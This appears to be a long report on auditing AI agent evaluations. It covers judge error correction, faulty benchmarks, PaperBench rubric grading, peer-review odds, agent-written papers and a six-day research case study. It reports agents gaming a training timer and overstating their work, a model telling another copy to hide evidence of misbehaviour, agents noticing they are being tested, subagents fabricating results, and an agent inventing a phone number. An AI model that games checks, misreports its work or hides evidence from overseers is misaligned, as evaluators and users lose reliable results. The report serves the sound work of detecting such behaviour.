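| 0.93 | 4.1% | 57.5% |
| 0.95 | 6.7% | 56% |
| 0.99 | 11.4% | 53.2% |

At a specificity of 0.90, false alarms would explain all 60 flags. The validation set therefore needs many honest runs to estimate specificity precisely. If it has 100 runs that people judged honest and the judge clears 95 of them, the 95% interval for specificity runs from about 0.89 to 0.98, and the estimated cheating rate could be from zero to 10%. With 1,000 honest runs and the same error rate, the range for the cheating rate narrows to roughly 5–8%. Both ranges for the cheating rate leave out uncertainty in the other figures.

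The choice of logs also affects how accurate the judge appears. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a balanced validation set with examples from each class, so that people see enough rare cases, but this changes the proportions of the classes. Suppose people check all 60 flagged passes and 60 of the 540 unflagged ones. They would expect to find 32 cases of cheating among the flagged runs and about one among the unflagged runs, so the judge's sensitivity would appear to be 97% instead of 80%, and its specificity would appear to be 68%. To correct this, the evaluator has to count each unflagged run in the sample nine times, because it represents nine unflagged runs.

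With only 60 flagged runs, people could read them all and remove the 28 false alarms, but the eight cases the judge missed would remain undetected. A random sample of 100 unflagged runs would contain none of those eight about one time in five, so a clean sample is weak evidence that the judge missed nothing. Kapoor and colleagues checked only flagged logs when they validated their judge, so the eight looked-up answers on AssistantBench are a minimum.

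The formula corrects a rate, but it can't identify which runs involved cheating. GPT-5 flagged 70% of the τ-Bench tasks, with a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.52, and the formula corrects this to the true figure of 50%. This match is guaranteed because the sensitivity and specificity were calculated from the same 50 tasks. Anyone removing the faulty tasks would still have to check them individually.

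### Relating labels to outcomes

A labelled behaviour affects an agent's score only if it is connected with whether runs succeed. For example, if an agent cheats only in runs that fail, the cheating hasn't raised its score. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend first counting how often each label occurs in successful and failed runs.

The next step is often to calculate a risk ratio, the success rate with the behaviour divided by the success rate without it. If agents succeed in 60% of the runs in which they check their work and 40% of the others, the ratio is 1.5. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, agents that verified their answers were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Agents that recovered from an error were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed.

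Telling agents to check their work may not raise scores by that much. An agent has to produce an answer before it can check it, so checking is partly a sign that the run was already going well. Kapoor and colleagues point out that removing one obstacle might also only expose the next. To find out, an evaluator would have to restore the run to the point of failure, fix the problem and let the agent continue, which was too expensive for them.

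Comparing runs of the same task removes some of these alternative explanations. On CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues found that agents succeeded 95% of the time when they repaired a paper's code directly and 68% of the time when they rewrote it from scratch. On the 26 tasks where agents had tried both methods, the rates were 96% for repairing and 68% for rewriting, so task difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. But agents may still resort to rewriting after a repair has failed, when the run is already going badly.

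### Repairing a benchmark

When a task itself is faulty, correcting the score requires correcting the benchmark. Of the 25 faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline, nine had an answer key that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. In several of the policy conflicts, the answer key included a cancellation that the policy forbade, so an agent that followed the policy failed.

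Kirgis and colleagues scored 13 agents by the share of tasks they solved five times out of five. The average was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% after they removed the faulty ones. The average on the faulty tasks, which made up half the benchmark, must therefore have been only 1.6%, so those tasks were nearly impossible to solve consistently.

The size of the increase partly reflects how the team searched. It began with tasks that agents almost never solved and applied its rubric only to failed runs. This method can find faults that make scores too low, but not faults that let agents pass when they shouldn't. The Amazon team had flagged 20 of the same tasks, good evidence that most of the faults are real. The corrected average could still be too high if some of the remaining tasks are too easy to pass.

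Nadgir and colleagues looked for errors in both directions on CORE-Bench. They compared each grade with what the agent had done:

| Grade | What the log shows | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The agent computed the answer, even if it ran only the code it needed | Kept the task |
| Correct | The agent guessed, or copied the answer from an existing file | Removed the task |
| Incorrect | The agent's method and answer were both sound | Corrected the task or its grading |
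| Incorrect | The agent made a mistake | Kept the task |
| Incorrect | The task needed data or software that was no longer available | Removed the task |

Errors were found in 15 of the 45 tasks and possible shortcuts in 20, with four tasks in both groups. Of these 31 tasks, 16 were removed and 15 were edited. Seven of the errors were in grading. In one case, the answer key contained a rounded number from a figure, and the grader rejected the unrounded number that the agent had correctly computed.

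Few of these faults mattered when the benchmark was new. Early agents often got stuck installing the right software versions, so they never got far enough to take a shortcut or give a correct answer that the grader rejected. The faults became visible only when agents improved, just as people were starting to treat the benchmark as finished.

This history suggests that better benchmarks would not make log reading unnecessary. Better design would have prevented some of the errors, including an answer key that listed the lowest value on a chart when the question asked for the highest. But the builders could not easily have foreseen others. During construction, three test runs of one task's code gave the same answer. Years later, several agents failed the task without making any apparent mistake, so the team ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied.

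A single round of reading logs isn't enough either. The team also cleaned its set of 30 tasks from other fields, leaving 24. After reading logs from 12 more agents, it had to remove another five.

The repairs make the near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench more credible, because the best agents kept them after the team had removed the known shortcuts.

### Measuring again without the exploit

When a task has a continuous score, the evaluator can sometimes remove the illegitimate part of a solution and measure what remains. The CIFAR speedrun is a contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one GPU. In one experiment, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had five runs of 100 million tokens to improve on a public solution that took 1.98 seconds.

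Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the baseline training time. According to the automatic timer, Fable 5 made training 22.0% faster. An audit showed that many of its changes had only affected the measurement, for example by moving work outside the timed period or looking for faster machines. The evaluators removed these changes from its best solution and timed it 200 times. It took 1.828 seconds, an improvement of 7.6%. Some of the difference between 22.0% and 7.6% could also be noise, because the timer had measured each solution only 4 to 16 times during the runs.

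The remaining gain was real. Fable 5 trained on smaller images first and larger ones later, a method common in other image contests but new to this one. Counting the whole run as a failure would have hidden this advance, and accepting the timer's result would have made it look about three times as large.

The logs also helped explain the exploits, which often began after Fable 5 had declared its work finished and the scaffold had told it to keep improving the score. Evaluators who restart agents to use up their budget, as Vals AI does, should therefore check the later part of the log especially carefully. In its notes, Fable 5 described real improvements as "genuine" but didn't use that word for its search for faster machines. But it presented some untimed preparation as an ordinary improvement, although the starting solution's time included that work. A rule stating which work counted towards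 the time would have made this case easier to judge.

In one run, Opus 4.8 listed the same idea of starting with smaller images but never tested it, because it wrongly recalled that a known solution already used it. A reader who saw only the score would know that Opus 4.8 failed to beat the record, but would need the log to learn that this mistake kept it from trying a method that worked.

When a model cheats on a pass-or-fail task, there is no partial result to recover, so the best remedy is usually to close the loophole and run the task again. METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so a clearer rule might also reduce the problem. Until the task is rerun, an evaluator should report two scores, one counting cheating as failure and the other counting it as success, as METR did.

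### Incomplete reasoning and awareness of testing

An agent's account of a run is weak evidence of what happened. In one final report on the CIFAR speedrun, Fable 5 took credit for parts of the solution it had been given, and gave the starting time as about 12 seconds when the recorded time was about 2.2 seconds. On CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues asked agents how confident they were in their answers. Their average confidence was 32%, although 93% of the runs succeeded. Agents were less confident in runs with more failed commands, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to success. Tool calls and their results are usually better evidence, because they record what the agent did.

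Visible reasoning is still useful because an agent's intentions often appear there before it acts on them. But the reasoning may be sparse or missing. In the UK AISI logs, two models used few reasoning tokens even at the "high" setting, and another left more than 75% of its comments blank. If a judge finds no plan to cheat in such a log, the agent may still have had one without writing it down.

OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, and METR welcomed the company's practice of not training against that reasoning. If developers punished models for writing down bad intentions, models might learn to leave them out. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour it saw was so obvious, and would be more worried by a future model that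 showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

Agents may also know that they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and some benchmarks are easy to recognise as tests. In AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages showed a folder path containing the word "benchmark". An agent that notices this might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or look for the grader.

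A scanner can find logs in which an agent mentions being tested, and evaluators can compare its behaviour there with its behaviour in other runs. But an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it, and Dubois and colleagues list detecting this awareness as an open problem in log analysis. They suggest comparing test logs with logs from real use. If an agent follows the rules in tests but breaks them in similar real work, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour, even if the logs contain no sign that it recognised the test.

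## Grading research that has no answer key

A log can show that an agent invented a result, but not whether an honest result was worthwhile. Someone still has to judge whether the question mattered, whether the experiments answered it, and whether the conclusion follows. When no program can make these judgments, evaluators have four main options.

| Grader | Cost | Reliability | Typical failure |
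|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rubric | Weeks to write, then tens of hours for a person to mark each submission, or tens of dollars for an LLM judge | A good LLM judge matched people on 83% of requirements | High marks for work that reproduces no result |
| Blind peer review | Hours from each reviewer and months of waiting | Two committees disagreed on about a quarter of papers | Luck decides many cases, and reviewers rarely check the code |
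| LLM reviewer | Low enough to review hundreds of papers | Barely separated accepted from rejected papers in one test | Rewards polished writing |
| Expert who knows the question | Days of scarce time | Unknown until a second expert grades the same work | Favours the expert's own approach |

### Rubric trees

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. CORE-Bench gives agents a paper's code, but in PaperBench they have to write it all themselves. They may search the web but not open the original authors' repository. Each submission must include a script that regenerates its results. The evaluators run this script on a clean machine so they can tell computed results from numbers the agent typed into a file.

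Whether an agent has replicated a paper is too broad a question to grade consistently, so PaperBench splits each paper into its main contributions, and keeps splitting until an expert could check each requirement in under 15 minutes. These requirements form a tree, which serves as the paper's rubric. The smallest requirements, called leaves, are graded pass or fail, and there are 8,316 of them across the 20 papers. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors.

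A leaf tests whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether its output matches the paper's result. Each item is also weighted by its importance relative to the other items on the same branch. For example, if a paper compares its new training method with an older one, the rubric might give the new method a weight of 3 and the older one a weight of 1.

| Part of the paper | Leaf | Weight | Mark |
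|---|---|---|---|
| New method (weight 3) | Code is correct | 1 | 1 |
| | Training ran | 1 | 1 |
| | Result matches | 2 | 0 |
| Older method (weight 1) | Code is correct | 1 | 1 |
| | Training ran | 1 | 1 |
| | Result matches | 1 | 0 |

Each part's score is the weighted average of its leaves, and the final score is the weighted average of the parts:

new method = (1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 0.50

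older method = (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67

whole paper = (3 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.67) / 4 = 0.54

This submission scores 54% without reproducing either result. Starace and colleagues give partial credit so that scores rise gradually as agents improve, but a score of 54% does not mean that the agent confirmed half of the paper's findings.

The number of leaves can also make the benchmark look larger than it is. Starace and colleagues argue that thousands of requirements partly make up for having only 20 papers. But an agent that misunderstands a paper will fail many of its leaves together, so the sample for a general claim about replication is still 20 papers.

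### Checking PaperBench's judge

The team used an LLM judge because marking one submission by hand can take tens of hours. For each leaf of the rubric, the judge gets the paper, the rubric and the ten most relevant files. To test the judge, the team compared several models' marks with those people had given, leaf by leaf, to partial replications of five papers.

| Judge model | F1 score | Cost per submission |
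|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini, which was almost as good as o1 at less than a tenth of the price. It still got about 17% of leaves wrong. These errors don't simply average out. If a judge is wrong equally often about passes and fails, with an error rate e, a submission that truly deserves a score s will get

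measured score = e + s × (1 − 2e)

With e at 0.17, a true score of 20% becomes 30%, and a true score of 90% becomes 76%. The judge's errors raise low scores, lower high ones, and shrink a 10-point gap between two agents to 6.6 points. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy of 63% would shrink the same gap to 2.6 points.

Evaluators still use the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as a judge. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), a study of agents whose scaffold compresses their context, used it to grade PaperBench submissions. Because the judge is so weak, similar scores under two conditions are poor evidence that the agents did equally well in both.

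The validation also did not include submissions designed to fool the judge, a gap that matters more as agents improve. Starace and colleagues left that test to later work.

### Current scores on replication

PaperBench's first scores, from early 2025, are now out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts at each paper, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%.

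Recent models score far higher. In its benchmark results for Qwen3.8, Alibaba's Qwen team lists 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, 88.8% for Claude Fable 5, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max. But *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports only 29.5% for GPT-5.5 on the full benchmark, and 33.7% for the best system tested.

Better models alone are unlikely to explain a gap of around 60 points, and evaluators run PaperBench in several ways. A cheaper version checks only whether the code looks right, without running it. In 2025, o1 scored 43.4% on that version and 24.4% on the full benchmark in the same scaffold. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Codex on only ten of the papers, without web browsing. Cost is one reason for such shortcuts. In the 2026 study with the lower scores, grading all 20 papers a single time cost about $832.

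A judge that wrongly failed 17% of satisfied requirements would give even a perfect submission only 83%. Scores above 90% therefore require a judge that makes fewer such mistakes, or one that passes requirements the submission didn't meet. Models may also have memorised the answers, because the papers date from 2024 and almost all have public code. Starace and colleagues expected this to become a problem for later models. PaperBench is probably close to saturated for the leading agents, but the published scores are too hard to compare to be sure.

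*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor that leaves agents more room for improvement. It has rubric trees for 93 papers in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics, and 81 of the tasks are private. Agents have to use each field's own simulation software. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59.1%, but scored above 90% on only 13 tasks. On 71 of the 93 tasks, no agent scored above 90%.

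The agents did worst at showing that their results supported the paper's claim. On a task about coupling light into an optical chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for running the simulation but 41.9% for validation. Across all agents, 304 attempts scored at least 80% on both building the model and running it, but only 53 of those passed 90% overall. The share of complete replications is therefore a better guide than the average score to whether an agent can replicate a paper.

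The order of the leading agents is less certain. GPT-6 Astra finished 0.9 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, but the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also an OpenAI model and was one of the agents it graded. Fable 5.1 refused 12% of the tasks, and on those it received the score of a weaker model, Claude Opus 5.

Rubrics suit replication because the result is known in advance, though an agent that correctly finds a published result to be wrong would fail the rubric item requiring a match. In new research, nobody can list the right findings beforehand, and a rubric that lists expected methods will penalise a better method that isn't on the list. Evaluators can still check that the work is careful by setting requirements that apply to any study, such as a fair baseline and several random seeds, but these don't measure the work's importance.

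### Peer review and the luck of acceptance

Conferences already judge new work by peer review. When the review is blind, reviewers don't know who wrote a paper, so an agent's paper can in principle compete on equal terms with papers written by humans.

This line of evidence began in 2025 with three workshop submissions from The AI Scientist-v2, a system built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI. The workshop's reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. They gave the one successful paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the acceptance threshold. Sakana AI had picked the three papers from a larger set the system generated. It said such workshops accept 60–70% of submissions, compared with 20–30% for the main conference, and judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

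Zochi, a system from the startup Intology, produced a paper that was accepted to the main conference of ACL 2025, a leading venue for language research. People made the figures and fixed formatting and small writing errors. That help probably didn't change the experiments, but it can affect how reviewers judge a paper, so the acceptance is better evidence about Zochi's research than about its ability to finish a manuscript alone.

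An acceptance reveals more when reviewers decide consistently. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tested its reviewers' consistency in 2014 by sending 166 submissions to two separate committees. Both accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. Two committees picking the same numbers of papers at random would have disagreed on about 39%. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%.

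A disagreement rate of a quarter understates how inconsistent the acceptances were, because most of the agreement was about rejections. In 2014, a paper that one committee accepted had only a 51% chance of being accepted by the other, while a paper that one committee rejected had an 18% chance. Many of those rejected papers were probably borderline, so a clearly weak paper should have a lower chance than 18%, though not zero.

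That makes it misleading to report only acceptances. If each weak paper has a 10% chance, the probability that at least one of n papers gets in is

1 − 0.9^n

| Weak papers submitted | Chance of at least one acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 30 | 96% |

A company that submits ten weak papers therefore has about a two-in-three chance of having an acceptance to announce. The odds are better at a workshop. If a weak paper has a 30% chance there, three submissions give a 66% chance of at least one acceptance.

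Sakana AI reported that it made three submissions, so readers can see how little its one acceptance establishes. One success in three is compatible with an acceptance rate anywhere from about 2% to 86%. Developers should also report how many papers the system generated before anyone chose which to submit, because a system that needs a person to find its one good paper among fifty is much less autonomous than one whose typical paper is good.

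### What 117 agent-written papers looked like to different graders

Reviewers usually see only the manuscript. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) showed how much they can miss as a result. It tested three agents: Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold, GPT-5.4 in Codex, and Kimi K2.5 in Kimi Code. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 computer science topics, from compilers to computer vision. In each attempt, the agent chose its own idea, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, guided by short instructions on good research practice. The agents produced 117 papers at about $9 each.

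Every paper then went through three kinds of review. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system, read only the manuscript and scored it on the ICLR conference's ten-point scale. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code and logs, so one of each paper's three reviews came from the agent that had written it. Finally, two members of the research team examined each paper, its files and the AI reviews.

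| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| AI score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper contradicts its own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too limited for the claims | 26% | 41% | 82% |

When an AI reviewer saw only the manuscripts, it rated Claude Code's papers as highly as typical human work. Its average score was 5.59 for human papers accepted by ICLR 2025 and 5.34 for rejected ones. When the code and logs were also available, every agent's score fell, and Claude Code's half-point lead over Codex almost disappeared. Codex mostly wrote honest papers about small experiments, while Kimi Code sometimes reported results for baselines it had never run.

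Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top venue. The evidence for poor quality is strong, because anyone can compare a number in a paper with the number in a results file. The verdict on the whole set depends more on the team's judgment. The human reviewers had read the AI reviews and knew that agents had written the papers. They concentrated on integrity because novelty is harder to judge objectively.

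The conclusion also does not imply that conferences would reject all 117 papers. If each paper had an independent 2% chance of acceptance, submitting all of them would give a 91% chance of at least one acceptance.

When Codex repeated the eight topics that needed GPUs on much faster hardware, its average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. This suggests that the weak point was experiment design rather than a lack of computing power, at least for the agents of early 2026. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so the fabrication rates should not be used as estimates for current agents.

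### How far to trust an AI reviewer

The study's 200 human-written ICLR papers, half accepted and half rejected, can be used to test the AI reviewer. Its average scores for the two groups differed by 0.25 points, while the human reviewers' averages differed by 1.52. If the AI's scores follow a bell curve, it would score a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

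The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI reviewer, because ICLR based its decisions largely on the human scores, so those scores were bound to match the decisions well. A second human committee is a fairer comparison. At NeurIPS in 2014, one committee accepted 51% of the papers that the other had accepted and 18% of those it had rejected, a ratio of 2.9 to 1. Zhang and colleagues read the AI reviews and classed them as acceptances for 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. The conferences and acceptance rates differ, but the AI reviewer still looks clearly worse than a second human committee.

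A favourable AI review therefore provides little information about a typical submission. ICLR accepts about 32% of papers, and by the figures above, a favourable review would raise a paper's chance of acceptance to only 41%.

The reviewer's developers at Stanford have reported a more encouraging result. The correlation between the reviewer's scores and those of a single human reviewer was 0.42, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers. Both findings can be right, because individual reviewers agree so little that matching one of them is a low standard, while a conference decision draws on several reviewers and a discussion.

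An AI reviewer's accuracy, when measured on human papers, may not carry over to agent-written ones. Good writing and good experiments often go together in human papers, but an agent can write fluently about an experiment that never happened. In the 117-paper study, Codex and Kimi Code got higher manuscript-only scores on topics that needed GPUs, but lower scores on the same topics once the reviewers could see the code and logs. Both kinds of AI reviewer also gave credit for candidly reported negative results where the human reviewers would not.

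The obvious remedy is access to the files, which outsiders often don't have. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable research systems and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. Without those, a reviewer can check that an experiment is possible but not that it produced the reported numbers.

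Evaluators should also avoid using a model to grade its own family. Claude Opus 4.7 leads the end-to-end discovery part of AstaBench, the Allen Institute for AI's benchmark, and a Claude model also grades that part (Ai2, 2026). The lead may be genuine, but it would be more convincing if a judge from another company gave the same ranking. Ding and colleagues cite an older case from chemistry, in which GPT-4, evaluating its own work, could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

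AI reviewers are most useful for narrow checks that a person can confirm, such as whether a table matches the results file or whether a reference exists, which takes a minute to verify. They are less useful for overall scores, because a person can't verify a number like 5.45.

### Experts who know the question

Someone who has spent months on a research question can see things an ordinary reviewer would miss. They know which datasets make the problem look too easy, which obvious ideas have already failed, and roughly how large an effect to expect. If an agent reports a surprisingly good result, they can often guess which mistake produced it and look for that mistake in the code. This is why a paper's authors grade the agents' attempts in shadow evaluations.

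The same knowledge can bias the grade. An expert may treat their own solution as the only good one, or mark an agent down for missing an idea that became obvious to them only after months of work. They may have a professional interest in showing that agents can't yet do their job, or in publishing a striking success. If they know that an AI wrote the paper, they may look harder for errors than they would in a colleague's work. These biases can raise or lower a grade, so an evaluator can't correct for them by adjusting every grade in one direction.

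Blinding removes some of an expert's biases. The evaluator could ask a few researchers to work on the same question under the same limits as the agent, put all the papers in one format, and have the expert grade them without knowing who wrote which. The human papers would also show how strict the expert is. If the expert rejects those too, rejecting the agent's paper is little evidence that agents do worse than people. The expert may still recognise an agent's style, so the evaluator should ask them to guess who wrote each paper and should report how often the guesses were right. Blinding also can't stop an expert from preferring their own method.

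A second grader who works independently would show how much of a grade is one person's taste. The gain in reliability can be estimated with the Spearman–Brown formula. If the scores of two graders have a correlation of r, the reliability of an average over k graders is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With the correlation of 0.41 between conference reviewers, one grader has a reliability of 0.41, two together have 0.58, and three have 0.68. It would take six graders to reach 0.8. Experts who know the question well may agree more than conference reviewers do, in which case fewer would be enough, but a study with one grader per paper can't measure how much graders agree.

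The second grader should ideally come from outside the original project. Two co-authors are likely to favour the same method, so their agreement would make the grade look more reliable without making it fairer. An outsider will need longer to understand the problem but can judge whether an unfamiliar approach is wrong or merely different.

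## Running a case study of one research project

An expert's grade is hard to interpret unless readers know what the agent had to answer, how much it could spend and who helped it. From their App Store experiment and a survey of earlier work, Kapoor and colleagues drew six recommendations for running a case study. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues follow most of them and add two more steps, an unpublished question and a record of forecasts. Together they give this procedure:

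1. State what the case study measures and what would count as success.
2. Choose a question whose answer the agent can't remember or look up.
3. Set budgets for time, model fees and computing.
4. Do dry runs and repair the scaffold.
5. Record forecasts before anyone sees a result.
6. Decide what help people may give, and document all the help they do give.
7. Monitor the agent while it works.
8. Read the logs.
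9. Publish the logs, grades and costs.

### The claim and the questions

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know whether a well-funded agent could answer an open-ended research question well enough to publish. Before the runs, they defined two standards in a survey of forecasters. To meet the high standard, the agent's paper had to earn at least a "weak accept" from the researchers who did the original work. The moderate standard required an answer that was new and defensible, or that impressed the reviewer, even if the paper as a whole was too poor to accept. With only the high standard, a badly written paper with a good idea would have counted the same as one without.

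Both questions came from NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public. The researchers who wrote each paper also wrote its question, and they left out any hints about promising approaches.

One paper, by David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of UK AISI with five others, was about the personas of language models, meaning their stable patterns of behaviour. The agent had to find out whether researchers can measure and control these patterns as positions in a "trait space" by changing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The agent had to produce a method for shifting behaviour, evidence on whether the traits were independent, and a test on at least one behaviour it hadn't trained directly.

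The other paper, by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and three colleagues, was about TabPFN and similar models, which use labelled examples to make predictions about new rows of a table without retraining. Their accuracy can fall without warning when the new rows differ from the examples, a problem called distribution shift. The agent had to design an alarm that responds to harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones. It also had to explain why the alarm works better on these models than on ordinary ones, so a general-purpose alarm would not fully answer the question.

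Using an unpublished question prevents contamination only until the research is published. The personas paper is now public, so anyone who repeats that task with a newer model would have to check that the agent hadn't read it. Kirgis and colleagues mention a concurrent study in the natural sciences that used published papers and graders who hadn't written them. Those graders had less reason to favour the original method, but the agents might have been able to find the answers.

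### Budgets and dry runs

Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw. It had a virtual machine, the open web, an email account, $3,000 for model fees and a separate allowance for renting GPUs. The papers' authors helped set the budgets by estimating how much computing the question needed. The deadline was 120 hours, later extended to 144. An agent could check its remaining time and money at any time.

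The agents could also get criticism before they finished. A subagent, a second model instance called by the main agent, read only the finished PDF and filled in a NeurIPS review form. The agents also had three outside AI reviewing tools, including refine.ink, for which they had one paid credit worth $60.

In earlier trials of the setup, GPT-5.3 Codex could not use OpenClaw effectively, so the team switched to Opus 4.8 and ran it on both questions with reasoning turned off. The Opus agents skimmed the literature and returned unreadable papers within a few days. The team didn't think the papers were worth an expert's time.

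For the main runs, the team raised the reasoning setting to "extra high" rather than the maximum, which often timed out. It also required agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient. The team then asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold, using the logs of the pilot runs. Fable 5 made sweeping changes in response to single incidents, and none of these changes seemed to fix the main problems.

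The pilots used the same two questions as the main runs, so the team was in effect practising on the test. To limit this, it made only changes that would suit any machine-learning project. Such practice should favour the agents, so it can't explain why they failed.

Dry runs are harder when the task involves outsiders. In the App Store experiment, Kapoor and colleagues stopped both dry runs before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. The setup still took about eight hours of a person's time and $50 in model fees.

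### Forecasts

Before sharing any results, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy to estimate the chance of meeting the high standard. The collaborators knew the details of the scaffold but not the research questions. Their estimates ranged from 10% or less to 95%.

A record like this shows whose expectations a result should change. If the two papers' outcomes were independent, someone who forecast a 10% chance of acceptance for each would expect both to be rejected 81% of the time, while someone who forecast 95% would expect this once in 400 times. The rejections are therefore strong evidence against the most optimistic forecast but do little to distinguish between the pessimistic ones.

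The forecasts about the agents' behaviour were more informative:

| Event | Forecasters who expected it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 | Yes, mainly tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic data |
| A loop of errors the agent can't resolve | 9 of 11 | No |
| Selective reporting of results | 7 of 11 | The team found none in the logs |
| Obvious formatting mistakes | 7 of 11 | Yes, both papers exceeded the page limit |
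| Misreporting or lying about an experiment | 4 of 11 | Only by subagents, and the main agents caught it |
| A catastrophic action | 2 of 11 | No |

Most forecasters predicted the poor research decisions but underestimated the engineering. Without the survey, the team could easily have believed afterwards that it had expected both.

The moderate standard is harder to score. The forecasters gave it a median 60% chance of being met, and the graders found a few minor results interesting. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the agents made no substantial progress on either question, but they don't say clearly whether this standard was met. The survey would have been better if it had named the person who would decide that.

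### Human help and monitoring

The team allowed itself to supply logins and repair the scaffold, but not to give advice on either question. It intervened three times.

- OpenClaw mishandled the cryptographic signatures that Anthropic attaches to a model's reasoning, which crashed the session. The team added a patch that restarted the session and directed the agent back to its project files.
- Near the original deadline, the agents had submitted papers that their own reviewer rated "weak reject", along with lists of what they would do next. The team gave them another 24 hours to do it.
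- The papers were so hard to follow that the team asked for more accessible versions.

The extra day and the request for a rewrite helped the agents, so this help can't explain why the papers were rejected. If the papers had been accepted, readers would have needed to know that a person had noticed the bad writing, because an agent working alone would have submitted the papers without rewriting them.

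The rules about help can also change what an agent does. In the App Store experiment, Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that they would judge it on how often it asked for unnecessary help, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. They suspect this instruction encouraged the agent to make up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. A safer instruction would list the facts an agent must never invent.

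Someone also has to watch the run as it happens. Kapoor and colleagues checked on the app agent once a day and still missed the phone number. They now recommend having a second agent monitor the first one's actions in real time. Live monitoring matters most when the agent has an email account and web access, because reading the log afterwards can't undo harm to other people. In AI Village, a long-running public experiment with groups of agents, some agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

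As a partial safeguard of this kind, the team had told each main agent to double-check its subagents' work, and the main agents caught five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented a result. But one agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository. Automatic monitoring could have flagged that at once.

### Six days of research

The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, used hundreds of hours of GPU time and typeset their papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, the agent working on tabular models traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. The OpenClaw bug was the only technical obstacle that required human help.

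The projects also began well. Africa and Nguyen were impressed by the literature reviews and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But the agents quickly gave up on those hypotheses. The personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It got some basic positive results from the first, ignored the other two, and stopped exploring after 5 hours. The tabular agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it committed to a paper arguing that no detector of the required kind could exist.

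After that, the work became more thorough but not more ambitious. The personas agent repeated its main negative finding on models of several sizes and from two families. It then gave a rival method the same training budget, and the result overturned its paper's headline claim. During the extra day, it tested one new method for nine hours on three GPUs, and the method failed. The tabular agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and every round ended in a "weak reject".

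The team found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with claims that would have been easier to publish and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. When a repeat of one experiment seemed to reverse the tabular agent's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The agents behaved much better than those in the 117-paper study a few months earlier.

Both agents left most of their model budget unspent. The personas agent used just over a third of its $3,000, and the tabular agent used about 40%.

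### The grades

| | Personas | Tabular models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "reject" | 1, "strong reject" |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

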